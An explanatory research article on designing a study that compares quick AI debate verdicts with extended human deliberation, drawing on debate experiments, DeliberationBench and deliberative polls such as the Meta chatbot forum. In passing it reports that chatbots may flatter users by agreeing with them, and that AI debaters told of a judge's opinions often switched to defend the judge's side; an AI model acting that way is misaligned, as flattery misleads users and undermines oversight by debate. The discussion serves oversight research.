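# Comparing quick AI debate verdicts with extended human deliberation: how to design the study

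## What is being compared, and why

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and chooses between them, often within minutes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes it as a training method in which the systems learn by arguing against each other and are rewarded according to the judge's decision, the debate verdict. Irving and colleagues hope that honest arguments will win, so that the systems learn to be honest.

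Experiments on debate have mostly used questions of fact, for which researchers have an answer key and can count the correct verdicts. Questions of value have no answer key, so one proposal is to compare debate verdicts with the views people reach through extended deliberation, meaning hours or days of balanced information, moderated small-group discussion and questions to experts. A deliberative poll measures those views by surveying a random sample of people before and after they deliberate, usually alongside a control group that does not.

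### A debate, from opening to verdict

One example is the proposal that AI chatbots should be "as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed" that they are talking to a chatbot. Under this proposal, a companion app could let a lonely customer believe that a person was writing back.

In Irving and colleagues' protocol, two AI systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing weaknesses in the other's case.

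In an invented debate on the chatbot proposal, Alice, the system arguing for it, first claims that constant reminders spoil the conversations that isolated people value most. Bob replies that comfort based on a false belief can become harmful when the user learns the truth. Alice then offers a compromise, a single notice at sign-up. She loses the debate because a user who has seen a notice has been informed, so Bob need only point out that she is now defending a different proposal. Irving and colleagues similarly say of their own example that a system that argues for a holiday in Alaska and switches to Hawaii halfway through should lose.

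A complete case on either side would branch into dozens of arguments and counterarguments, and the debate follows only one path through them. The reasoning is that if both systems are strong, each picks the line most likely to win, so the outcome of one path is evidence about the rest. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. The claim applies to only part of the debate over the chatbot proposal. Bob can refute a lie about how users react to disclosure, but if Alice holds that comfort outweighs honesty, she has not told a lie, and it is unclear what refuting her would involve.

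In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a recent version with human judges. Each AI debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge had about 600 words to read. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each round because earlier work had found that judges favour whoever speaks second. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading, and rated their confidence each time. For comparison, the researchers also ran a consultancy condition, in which one AI argues unopposed for one answer and the judge may ask questions.

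The topics were ten scientific and technological developments, and by design about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain (51.25% before, 48.75% after). A study of value questions also needs a consultancy condition, because without one researchers couldn't tell whether the clash of arguments had changed a judge's mind or any articulate AI would have done so. Guessing between two options gives 50%, and after debate the judges were still wrong about four times in ten, even though these questions have correct answers.

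### The same question in a deliberative poll

Ordinary polls record opinions that people may never have examined. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, aims to record the opinions they would hold after examining them. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call the argument for this method fundamentally counterfactual, because the result represents a hypothetical, better-informed public. They add that participants still choose among options someone else fixed in advance.

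The chatbot proposal has been through this process. In October 2023 Meta, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team held a "Community Forum" on chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. In the United States, the polling firm YouGov first surveyed 4,082 adults. A first survey like this records the baseline view, the opinion people report before any debate or deliberation. Of these adults, 1,357 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 968 of them and assigned the other 389 to a control group, which would answer this survey and a second one, with no discussion in between.

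Participants worked from briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, that gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Over a weekend they alternated between small groups on video and plenary sessions. Software moderated the groups by managing the queue of speakers, nudging people who had stayed silent and intervening when someone was uncivil. Towards the end of each discussion, the group chose questions for panels of competing experts to answer in the plenary. A second survey then recorded views after the deliberation, and 393 American participants and 238 members of the control group completed it.

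Before deliberation, 60.9% of the participants opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user. Afterwards, 71.0% did. Support fell from 23.4% to 18.7%, and "do not know" from 7.9% to 2.7%, so about half of the net gain in opposition corresponds to fewer undecided people. The shift on a question is the change from the baseline view to the later view, here about ten percentage points. YouGov recruits from people who have opted in to its panels, so the forum approximated a random sample through matching and weighting. These figures cover only the participants, so an analyst has to subtract any change in the control group before attributing the shift to deliberation.

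The forum also considered related proposals. Support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible when the user is informed rose from 47.1% to 51.7%, and the share preferring a notice at first registration rose from 30.4% to 38.7%. Alice offered that notice as a compromise in the debate and lost the verdict because of it, whereas the forum's participants could weigh it as a separate proposal. A study comparing the two procedures therefore has to account for this difference as well as the difference in how long they take.

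### The missing answer key

Irving and Askell, who advocate AI debate, describe the problem that motivates this comparison in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They want to use debate where no other source of truth exists, because if one existed, AI systems could be trained on it directly. But without one, we can't measure whether a debate reached the right answer. They propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not, and working up to value-laden questions later. They suggested using human debaters as stand-ins because AI systems could not yet sustain a debate in ordinary language. AI systems can now do so, but there is still no answer key for value questions.

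They list nine things to look for in a test question and admit that some conflict. The table gives a rough assessment of the chatbot proposal on each one.

| What Irving and Askell look for | The chatbot proposal |
|---|---|
| True answers are known | No |
| False answers are plausible | Both answers had supporters at the outset |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Probably, about effects on users; less clearly, about which effects matter more |
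| A definitive argument would be longer than the debate allows | Yes |
| The judge can check some facts | Only if debaters may quote sources |
| No "tells" that betray a liar | Largely met by written debates between AI systems |
| Enough questions, judges and debaters for statistics | Feasible; the 2023 forum alone had 38 proposals |
| Known biases to test (optional) | None built in |
| A realistic task (ideally) | Yes |

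Only the first requirement fails completely. Extended human deliberation could fill that gap as a reference standard, which is a measurement researchers use to check a quicker one. The reference standard may itself contain error.

Irving and Askell's definition of their target gives the idea some support. People answer questions about their values badly for several reasons, including bias, missing knowledge and limited capacity to think a problem through. The target is the answer a person would give if they had those biases pointed out in a helpful way, had access to all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this condition reflective equilibrium. A deliberative poll moves people modestly towards it by giving them some knowledge, some opposing views and a weekend to consider them.

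Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans, and they expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even in reflective equilibrium. They also write mainly about the values of a single person, while a deliberative poll reports percentages of a group. They come closest to comparing quick verdicts with longer deliberation when they briefly suggest identifying good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, known experts, or "people given more time to think". They add that an experimenter would still need a source of truth to find out whether any such filter works. So they offer longer thought as a practical way to screen judges, but they don't call it a standard of correctness.

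Later work on debate has avoided this difficulty. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), including Irving, outline a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Their setting is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They restrict it to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, and exclude questions that involve value judgements. They consider the setting low-stakes partly because they expect human judges to have less systematic bias on these restricted questions. Even there, they have to assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. That assumption is hard even to state for value questions, because "correct" has no agreed meaning.

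### Three claims, two of them testable

Researchers who compare debate verdicts with a deliberative poll might claim that the verdicts match post-deliberation views, that debate moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation, or that the verdicts are correct. These claims are easy to confuse.

Matching compares where people end up. If 71% of a panel (all the people who take part in one extended deliberation) oppose the chatbot proposal at the end, the verdicts match if about 71% of judges decide against it. Movement compares how much opinion shifts, and in which direction. Two invented examples show the difference. In the first, 70% of judges oppose the proposal before they read anything and 70% decide against it afterwards. The verdicts closely match the panel, but the debate has not changed the overall level of opposition. In the second, opposition among judges rises from 40% to 50%.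 The judges have moved in the same direction as the panel and by as many points, but they are still 21 points away from it. A study that reports only one of these results can make debate seem more or less like deliberation than it is. It can report movement only if it asks judges for their view before they read anything.

This design cannot show whether a verdict is correct. The judges and the panel may share a mistaken belief about how users react when they discover the truth, or a prejudice about people who seek company from software, and their agreement would hide the error. If they disagree, the comparison does not show which side is wrong. On value questions, closeness to the panel's verdict would be some evidence of correctness if "correct" means what people would say at reflective equilibrium and if a weekend of deliberation takes people nearer to that equilibrium. The design depends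 on the second condition but cannot test it.

### What researchers have and have not done

In the full comparison, AI systems would argue both sides of a value question before human judges, and a panel of people would deliberate at length on the same question. A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that does this, though several come close to doing one half of it.

Carro and colleagues had some of their judges deliberate in small groups after reading a debate, but the claims were factual, and the discussion was part of the judging, with no separate panel as a standard for comparison. They also cite an earlier debate experiment that used subjective questions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the effect of ordinary chatbot conversations, not debates, with the results of completed deliberative polls. *Improving Group Deliberation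 through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment, with no AI debate or verdicts, in which some participants reflected with an AI's guidance before joining a human discussion. Their opinions moved about as far overall as those of people who had prepared without the AI (0.73 points, against 0.76 and 0.79 in the other two conditions).

For now the reference standard has to come from people. Simulating the panel with AI would save a great deal of money, but the results so far are discouraging. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares such a simulation with a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built AI agents from the records of survey respondents and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes, and debate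 brought no consistent improvement over having each agent reason alone.

Records of such people exist, and their number is growing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers another forum, held in October 2024, on how AI agents and users should interact. The possible approaches differ first on whether to rely on records like these. One approach is to put the exact questions from finished deliberative polls to new debate judges and compare their verdicts with the recorded results. A second is to randomly assign people from a single pool to judge debates or to deliberate during the same weeks. A third is to reject deliberated opinion as the standard, on the grounds that group discussion has distortions of its own and that agreement with it would prove little about a verdict's quality.

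## The case for reusing finished deliberative polls

Deliberation is the expensive half of the comparison, and others have already paid for much of it. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt report in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that over 150 deliberative polls have been completed in 50 countries. Each poll records what people thought about exactly worded proposals before and after they deliberated. Researchers who gave debate judges the same wording would have to pay only for the judges.

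The same three researchers built DeliberationBench from records of this kind to assess the influence of ordinary chatbots. Their argument for it also applies to debate with little change.

### Agreeing on the process instead of the answer

Suppose chatbots are making their users more favourable to a wealth tax. Supporters of the tax will probably welcome this, and opponents may call it manipulation. They would have to agree about the tax before they could settle the dispute directly. Hewitt and colleagues instead ask whether the chatbot moves people the way a deliberative poll would. Both sides can accept the poll as a standard before they know its result, because the organisers choose participants at random and balance the materials.

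Hewitt and colleagues add that participants learn facts they would otherwise have missed, and that those who change their minds do so mostly for reasons they endorse. Kroner Dale and colleagues openly present this as an assumption, saying that the benchmark makes sense only if the shifts come mainly from influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. *Deliberative Distortions?* offers some support for the assumption. It analysed 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue, from 21 deliberative polls, and found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become uniform, to move towards the nearer extreme or to adopt the views of their socially advantaged members.

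A supporter of AI debate and a sceptic could both accept a poll even if they disagree about humanlike chatbots, so long as both think the 2023 panel reached its view fairly. Using an archived poll also means that nobody running the debates can alter its briefing materials or results.

### How DeliberationBench works

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals, grouped into 12 topics, from four polls of Americans.

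| Poll | Participants | Topics | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes; benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets; alternative energy | 12 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2023) | 582 | Ranked-choice voting; obstacles to voting | 8 |
| Meta Community Forum on chatbots (2023) | 393 | Six topics on how chatbots should behave | 36 |

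Hewitt and colleagues date the third poll to 2022, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room* dates it to June 2023. More than half of the proposals come from the chatbot forum, which had the smallest panel.

For the AI side, the researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant rated the proposals in one randomly chosen topic, talked to one of six AI models, then rated them again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers told the models to hide their names but did not instruct them to persuade anyone. Participants started from an editable message asking the chatbot to be their discussion partner. They sent between two and ten messages, with an average of 6.6, and talked for ten minutes on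 average.

Participants had a 75% chance of discussing their topic and a 25% chance of discussing travel instead. The study included a travel group because half the topics concern chatbots, and ten minutes with a chatbot might change someone's opinion of chatbots whatever they discuss.

### What the conversations changed

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Some of that movement is chance, since people rarely give identical ratings twice, but the shifts were significantly larger than in the travel group.

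The main test compares each proposal's average shift after the AI conversations with its average shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to do better after the conversations too. The association was statistically significant for the US policy proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but the researchers found no evidence of an association in the travel group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues published the final version of the paper in July 2026 with the same results.

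A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no association, not how strong the association is. Hewitt and colleagues show the correlations and their 95% confidence intervals only in charts. As a rough guide, an ordinary correlation test on 29 or 36 independent proposals would produce these p-values at a correlation of about 0.4. The true figure could be higher or lower, because proposals within a topic are related and may shift together. Noise in both sets of averages also tends to make any real association look weaker.

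The travel group's result is weaker evidence than it looks because the group had only a quarter of the participants. Spread over 12 topics, that is about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group. Averages from the smaller group are noisier, so an association of the same size would have been harder to detect there. Directly testing the difference between the two groups' associations would be more convincing than finding that one is significant and the other is not.

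Hewitt and colleagues also found that the conversations differed little from model to model. They find this somewhat reassuring but call it a snapshot. About 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. All six models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The conversations differed from the polls on two other measures. The spread of opinion on a proposal (its standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the original polls but rose after the AI conversations, by 0.11 on the US policy proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The rise was significant on its own (p < 0.01) but not when compared with the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that the conversations did not narrow opinion than that they widened it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p =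 0.02) but did not change significantly after the conversations (a rise of 0.03 points, p = 0.71). The researchers had not planned the partisan analysis in advance.

They suggest that chatbots may flatter users by agreeing with them more than a political opponent would in person, but they did not test this explanation.

The partisan gap is probably the more useful of these measures for a debate study. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) covers two Meta forums, including the one on chatbots, and reports that opinion consistently converged in the control groups, which only answered surveys, but converged on some issues and diverged on others among people who deliberated. A narrower spread of opinion is therefore not a reliable sign of deliberation.

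### Turning an archived poll into a debate test

DeliberationBench did not test debate. Participants steered an open conversation with one AI that had no side to defend and no opponent to correct it, and nobody gave a verdict. Hewitt and colleagues do not propose a debate version, but researchers could build one by changing four parts of the experiment.

They would start by having one debater argue for adopting each proposal and another argue for rejecting it, since nearly all of the 65 are single statements that people rate from "oppose" to "support". The debaters would be two copies of the same model, with sides assigned by coin toss. If they chose their own answers, both might choose the same one, given how similarly the six models influenced people. Both debaters would see the proposal's exact wording and any notes that the poll's participants saw. For the chatbot proposal, a note defines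 informing users as "somehow reminding or notifying" them. This confirms that Alice's notice at sign-up belongs to a different proposal, and telling the debaters so beforehand would keep them from spending the debate on that question.

The next change is to generate the debates in advance and have many judges read each transcript. In DeliberationBench, every participant had a different conversation, which they helped shape. The debate version would need several transcripts per proposal, because otherwise one unusually good argument could decide the result. A fixed transcript also can't adapt to flatter its reader. If flattery explains why the chatbots left the partisan gap intact, the gap should shrink more after debates than after open conversations, and the study could check this at no extra cost.

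The archive contains ratings from 0 to 10 but no verdicts, so each judge should rate the proposal before reading, give a verdict for one side after reading, and then rate the proposal again. Researchers can then compare the shift between the two ratings directly with the shift in the poll. For the verdict, researchers should ask judges which answer is right, since a judge may think that Alice argued better and still disagree with her. A choice between two sides leaves out people in the middle. After the 2023 forum, about 10% of the American participants neither supported nor opposed the chatbot proposal. If they had to pick a side, the verdict against it could be anywhere between 71% and 81% without anyone changing their opinion.

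The last change is to the comparison groups. A debate on an unrelated subject would replace the travel conversation. In a consultancy arm, the AI would argue for the proposal with half of the judges and against it with the other half. The two halves will probably move in opposite directions. Their average shows which case persuades people more when each goes unanswered. If that average matches the polls as well as the debates do, having the debaters answer each other has not improved the match. An arm with DeliberationBench's open conversation would also be worth keeping, because without it, a difference from the published result could be due to newer models or different participants rather than debate.

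Archived results, unlike those of a new poll, may be in the debaters' training data. Meta, for example, released the results of the chatbot forum so that companies, researchers and governments could use them (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). If Bob tells the judges that a panel of informed citizens ended up 71% against the proposal, some judges will defer to the panel, and the agreement between verdicts and panel becomes circular. The researchers can forbid debaters to cite the polls and search the transcripts for breaches. They will find it harder to rule out that a model argues one side better because its training data included the outcome. The cleanest test would use a poll whose results have not yet been published.

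### How quickly the archive ages

According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, the 2019 America in One Room poll also covered health care, immigration and foreign policy. DeliberationBench includes none of these topics. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the most recent poll. They prioritized recent polls and stable topics, and accepted that some of the proposals they kept, such as those about chatbots, might matter less to democratic debate. This is a loss for a study of value questions, because some of the disputes people care about most also become outdated fastest.

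Some of the remaining proposals are also out of date. One would repeal the estate tax, described as "currently" applying to fortunes of at least $11 million, but that threshold has since risen. *America in One Room*, a page by Helena, which convened the 2023 poll on democratic reform, reports that 37 states had passed laws on voter registration in about a year, and that 14 had passed or proposed bills for some form of ranked-choice voting. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, generative AI had moved beyond chatbots by Meta's next forum a year later, and users had begun to explore agents that act on their behalf.

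Researchers can detect part of this by comparing baseline views. If 45% of new judges oppose the chatbot proposal before reading anything, compared with 60.9% of the forum's American participants in 2023, then either opinion has moved or the judges differ from those participants in other ways. In either case, the researchers should set the proposal aside under a rule they fixed in advance. A matching baseline is less informative, because new facts could change what a panel would conclude after a weekend of discussion without changing first impressions.

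Hewitt and colleagues concede the problem and expect many of the proposals they selected to need new polling soon. Kroner Dale and colleagues reply that the benchmark needs a continual supply of polls, which they consider feasible if the groups that run them get enough funding. Some new material already exists. According to Votebeat's *Support for early voting, voter ID grows among Pennsylvanians* (2025), voters in Pennsylvania deliberated about early voting and voter identification in June 2025, and two of the 65 proposals deal with those subjects. But if the archive needs regular renewal, the argument from cost is weaker, because reuse only spreads the cost of deliberation over many studies.

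### Different people, fixed words

The survey organisation NORC drew the sample for the democratic reform poll from registered voters. The AI conversations took place years later with people recruited through a website for paid studies. Those participants resembled the country reasonably well in gender, age and ethnicity (53% were women, 46% were 45 or older and 32% were not white), but people who match on all three can still respond differently to an argument. If debate verdicts differ from an archived result, the cause may be the debates, the judges or the intervening years, and researchers cannot tell which from the archive.

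When the authors looked separately at groups defined by party or by initial attitude, the shifts after AI conversations still correlated with those in the polls, so differences in the mix of parties and starting views are unlikely to explain the whole result. They could make this check only by party for the three America in One Room polls, because the other breakdowns are unpublished. They also have to assume, as Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge, that another random sample would not have shifted dramatically differently. All the data come from the United States, and Hewitt and colleagues limit their conclusions accordingly.

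Comparing shifts in opinion is safer here than comparing final opinions. A sample that starts ten points more favourable to a proposal than the panel did can still shift in the same way, but its final opinion will probably differ.

The wording is a different problem, because the archived figures apply only to the exact sentence that participants rated. One of the voting proposals would require voting in person on election day and end both postal and early voting, with an exception for illness or disability. A debater could win by attacking whichever half is less popular and ignoring the other. Researchers running a new poll could split the proposal in two, but with an archived poll they can only use it as written or drop it. The same is true of the estate tax proposal, which contains an outdated figure.

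### Why the benchmark should not become a target

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to score well on DeliberationBench. They consider a correlation near zero concerning, and a negative one especially so, but they do not treat a correlation of one as the ideal. A model might move people in the same direction as a poll by using faulty arguments or leaving out relevant facts. It might also do better than the poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the panel never heard. Hewitt and colleagues would therefore examine each large divergence individually, with particular suspicion where it benefits the company that makes the model. There is ample reason for such suspicion with the chatbot proposals, which include whether a chatbot may use people's online activity to personalise its answers.

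Kroner Dale and colleagues want developers to report results when they release new models. Because experiments with people are slow, the researchers plan to test each model on simulated users first and recruit real ones only if the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to validate the simulation on experimental data, and a debate version would need the same validation. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges correct their mistakes but did not help weaker AI models, so an AI judge may be a poor substitute for a person.

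The warning about training applies more strongly to debate, which Irving and colleagues originally proposed as a training method. Suppose developers adjusted the debaters, the length of the debate and the judges' instructions until the verdicts reproduced all 65 archived results. The agreement would then be weak evidence of how debate performs on a new question. Developers could keep some independent evidence by withholding a share of the proposals until the design is final. They should preferably withhold whole topics, since tuning a system on two proposals about ranked-choice voting also helps it a good deal with a third.

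## The case for running debate and deliberation side by side

Researchers cannot use an archived poll to separate the effect of the debates from that of different judges or the passage of time. To attribute a difference to the procedure, they need a new study in which all participants come from the same population and answer identically worded questions during the same weeks. This design has no obvious advocate in the literature on AI debate, but the argument for it is the same as for any controlled experiment.

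A side-by-side study would also test whether deliberation is inherently slow, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They hold that people cannot compress the work of understanding other perspectives and updating their beliefs without losing the change in preferences that gives deliberation its value. This matters to anyone who hopes to replace a weekend of discussion with a few minutes of reading. They cite America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll, in support. But that experiment compared people who deliberated for a weekend with people who only answered surveys. No group deliberated for just an hour, so the experiment cannot show how much a shorter procedure would lose.

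### Five arms and what they isolate

The study needs five arms, groups of participants who differ only in what they do between two surveys. The table describes each arm for the chatbot proposal and gives invented results, assuming random assignment made the arms comparable and ignoring sampling noise.

| Arm | What participants do between the surveys | Opposed before | Opposed after |
|---|---|---|---|
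| Survey only | Nothing | 50% | 53% |
| Briefing only | Read balanced arguments for and against | 50% | 58% |
| Consultancy | Read one AI's unopposed case, for or against | 50% | 57% |
| AI debate | Read a debate and give a verdict | 50% | 60% |
| Extended deliberation | Read the briefing, talk in small groups, question experts | 50% | 65% |

Opposition rises by three points even among people who do nothing, perhaps because of a news story about a companion app. Subtracting those three points leaves an effect of seven points for debate and twelve for deliberation. If the study had only these three arms, researchers might report that debate has more than half the effect of deliberation.

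The briefing-only arm changes that interpretation, because reading the booklet alone moves opinion by five points. The debate therefore adds only two points to the effect of a balanced text, while deliberation adds seven. The consultancy arm moves opinion by four points, averaged over the cases for and against, so having the two AI systems answer each other adds three points to the effect of their separate cases.

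The study is designed to measure the difference between deliberation and debate, which is five points here. Deliberators spend more time, meet people unlike themselves and hear from experts, so the five arms can't show which of these accounts for the difference. To test whether time is the crucial factor, researchers could add a shorter form of group deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one candidate, the Habermas Machine. Participants write down their opinions, an AI system drafts statements of common ground, and the participants rank and criticise the drafts before the system revises them. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes, and groups ended up less divided than they began.

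### Why some people should only read

Debate transcripts and briefing booklets both give people something to read. If reading produces most of a deliberative poll's effect, debate could match the poll even if the contest between debaters contributed nothing. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from reading.

*When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) examines an Australian citizens' jury, a small panel of citizens who considered an environmental question together. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer argue that much of deliberation happens inside a person's head and that theorists have overemphasized the talking. However, this evidence comes from a single jury, and jurors who had already changed their attitudes during the information phase had less reason to change them again.

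Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, used random assignment to separate the effect of formal discussion from the effects of the rest of a deliberative poll. In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend considering the future of the local airport and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new commercial development. All of them had received briefing materials on both issues. Half of the small groups discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax sharing first. Everyone retook the survey before switching topics, when each person had formally discussed one issue but had only read or talked casually about the other.

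On tax sharing, nearly all the change in opinion came from the formal discussion. Farrar and colleagues measured support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing against local control on an index from −1 to 1. People who had just discussed the issue moved by 0.313 towards sharing, while those who had discussed the airport instead barely moved (−0.012). When the second group then discussed tax sharing, it moved by 0.318.

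The pattern for the airport was different. People who had discussed it moved by 0.168 towards ending the service rather than expanding it, and people who had not discussed it moved by 0.085. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.392), and neither group moved noticeably afterwards. Most of the change seems to have come before the weekend, from the booklet or from conversations at home. Farrar and colleagues suspect that views on the airport had less room to change because people already knew the arguments. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

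In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) summarise this experiment and one other as showing little or no change among people who only received information. That summary fits the tax-sharing result better than the airport result. New Haven also lacked a true briefing-only arm, since everyone there expected a weekend of discussion. People who expect to justify their opinions to others tend to reason more carefully, as Fishkin and colleagues note, so they may also read more carefully.

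A side-by-side study can reduce this problem but not remove it. The briefing-only participants should receive the same booklet on the same day as the deliberators, and both groups should take a short factual quiz in the second survey. In New Haven, the average score on eight such questions rose from 36.8% to 59.1% over the whole poll. If the briefing-only participants learn much less than the deliberators, some of the gap in opinion may be due to unread booklets.

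### The deliberation arm: America in One Room

America in One Room is a good template because Fishkin and colleagues describe it in detail and ran it with a large control group. NORC recruited registered voters from its randomly sampled AmeriSpeak panel. In September 2019, 526 of them travelled to Dallas, and all but three stayed to the end. Another 844 voters from the same panel formed the control group.

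The participants arrived on a Thursday afternoon and left after lunch on Sunday. They considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked the briefing materials. Each participant stayed in the same group of about 13 throughout. Group discussions alternated with plenary sessions, as in the chatbot forum, and each lasted 90 minutes. Groups could put questions to neutral fact-checkers as well as to the expert panels. Participants never voted or raised a hand. Instead, they gave their final views by rating each proposal from 0 to 10 in a confidential questionnaire, which should have reduced the pressure to agree with the group.

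Some of the changes were very large.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
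| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a publicly funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On 22 of them, the average Republican and the average Democrat moved closer together. They count this movement as significant on 20 of the 26, after comparison with the control group, which changed very little. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans also warmed by 13 points and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14. Among the 21 less divisive proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

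A study meant to compare quick judgement with extended thought should give its deliberators fewer proposals than the template has. If each of the five subjects had one group session and one plenary, participants had three hours per subject for about nine proposals, or roughly 20 minutes per proposal. A judge could read a 1,200-word debate in about five minutes. The two procedures therefore differ much less in time per question than "a weekend of deliberation" suggests.

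The study could also run the deliberation online, so all five arms take part from home. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes the 2021 poll on climate and energy, in which 962 people deliberated by video in 104 small groups with an automated moderator, and 661 others served as controls. The deliberators changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 propositions, and they rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators. Online deliberation also avoids travel and hotel costs, and the software produces a transcript of every discussion almost immediately.

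### Settings for the debate arm

The nearest precedent for the debates is an earlier experiment on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which Carro and colleagues cite in their work with human judges. AI systems debated 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

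Before the debates, the researchers asked each model for its own answer to each question five times, then again with the question reworded. They started with 300 questions and dropped those on which any model's answer changed with the wording. They treat the answer a model gives consistently as its "belief" and call this measure relatively weak.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Alternatively, the models may mostly favour the side with the better arguments, or the side that the AI judge also favoured from the start. The AI judge chose the same answer in 84.5% of repeated simultaneous debates on a question, whoever was debating, and the researchers suspect that its prior views played a substantial role. They could not measure the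 judge's accuracy because the questions had no answer key. They suggest using human judges in future work, and the debate arm would supply them.

Debaters have an advantage when they argue for their own view, which makes it harder to assign sides fairly. Two copies of the same model are equally strong, but they also have the same leanings. If the model consistently opposes humanlike chatbots, Bob always argues for the model's own view and Alice always argues against it, even if a coin toss decides which copy plays Alice. Researchers should measure the model's leaning on every proposal before the debates, as Carro and colleagues did, and look for a second model of similar strength that leans the other way. They can then run half of the debates with each model. If every strong model leans the same way on a proposal, researchers can't remove the advantage and should report the leaning next to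 the result.

The two sides should also write simultaneously, as they did for the human judges, so that each side sees only the previous rounds. When the debaters took turns in the 2025 experiment, the AI judge favoured the second speaker, who had the last word, in almost every pairing of models.

Debaters of unequal strength would also distort the result. In the simultaneous debates, o3 won more than 70% of the time, so a study that always gave the stronger model one side would partly measure the models' relative strength. Newer systems have since overtaken all four models, so a study should use a current one, keep the same version throughout and measure its leanings again. It should also tell the debaters nothing about the judges. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Without a description,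 it rarely switched from its own side.

Three turns of about 200 words per side, as in the 2025 experiment, would give judges about 1,200 words to read. That is twice the length of the debates in the later experiment with human judges. Value questions probably need the extra room, because each side has to establish some facts and then argue about how much they matter. The debaters should receive the same briefing booklet as the deliberators but be free to go beyond it, since superior knowledge is part of what AI debaters are supposed to offer.

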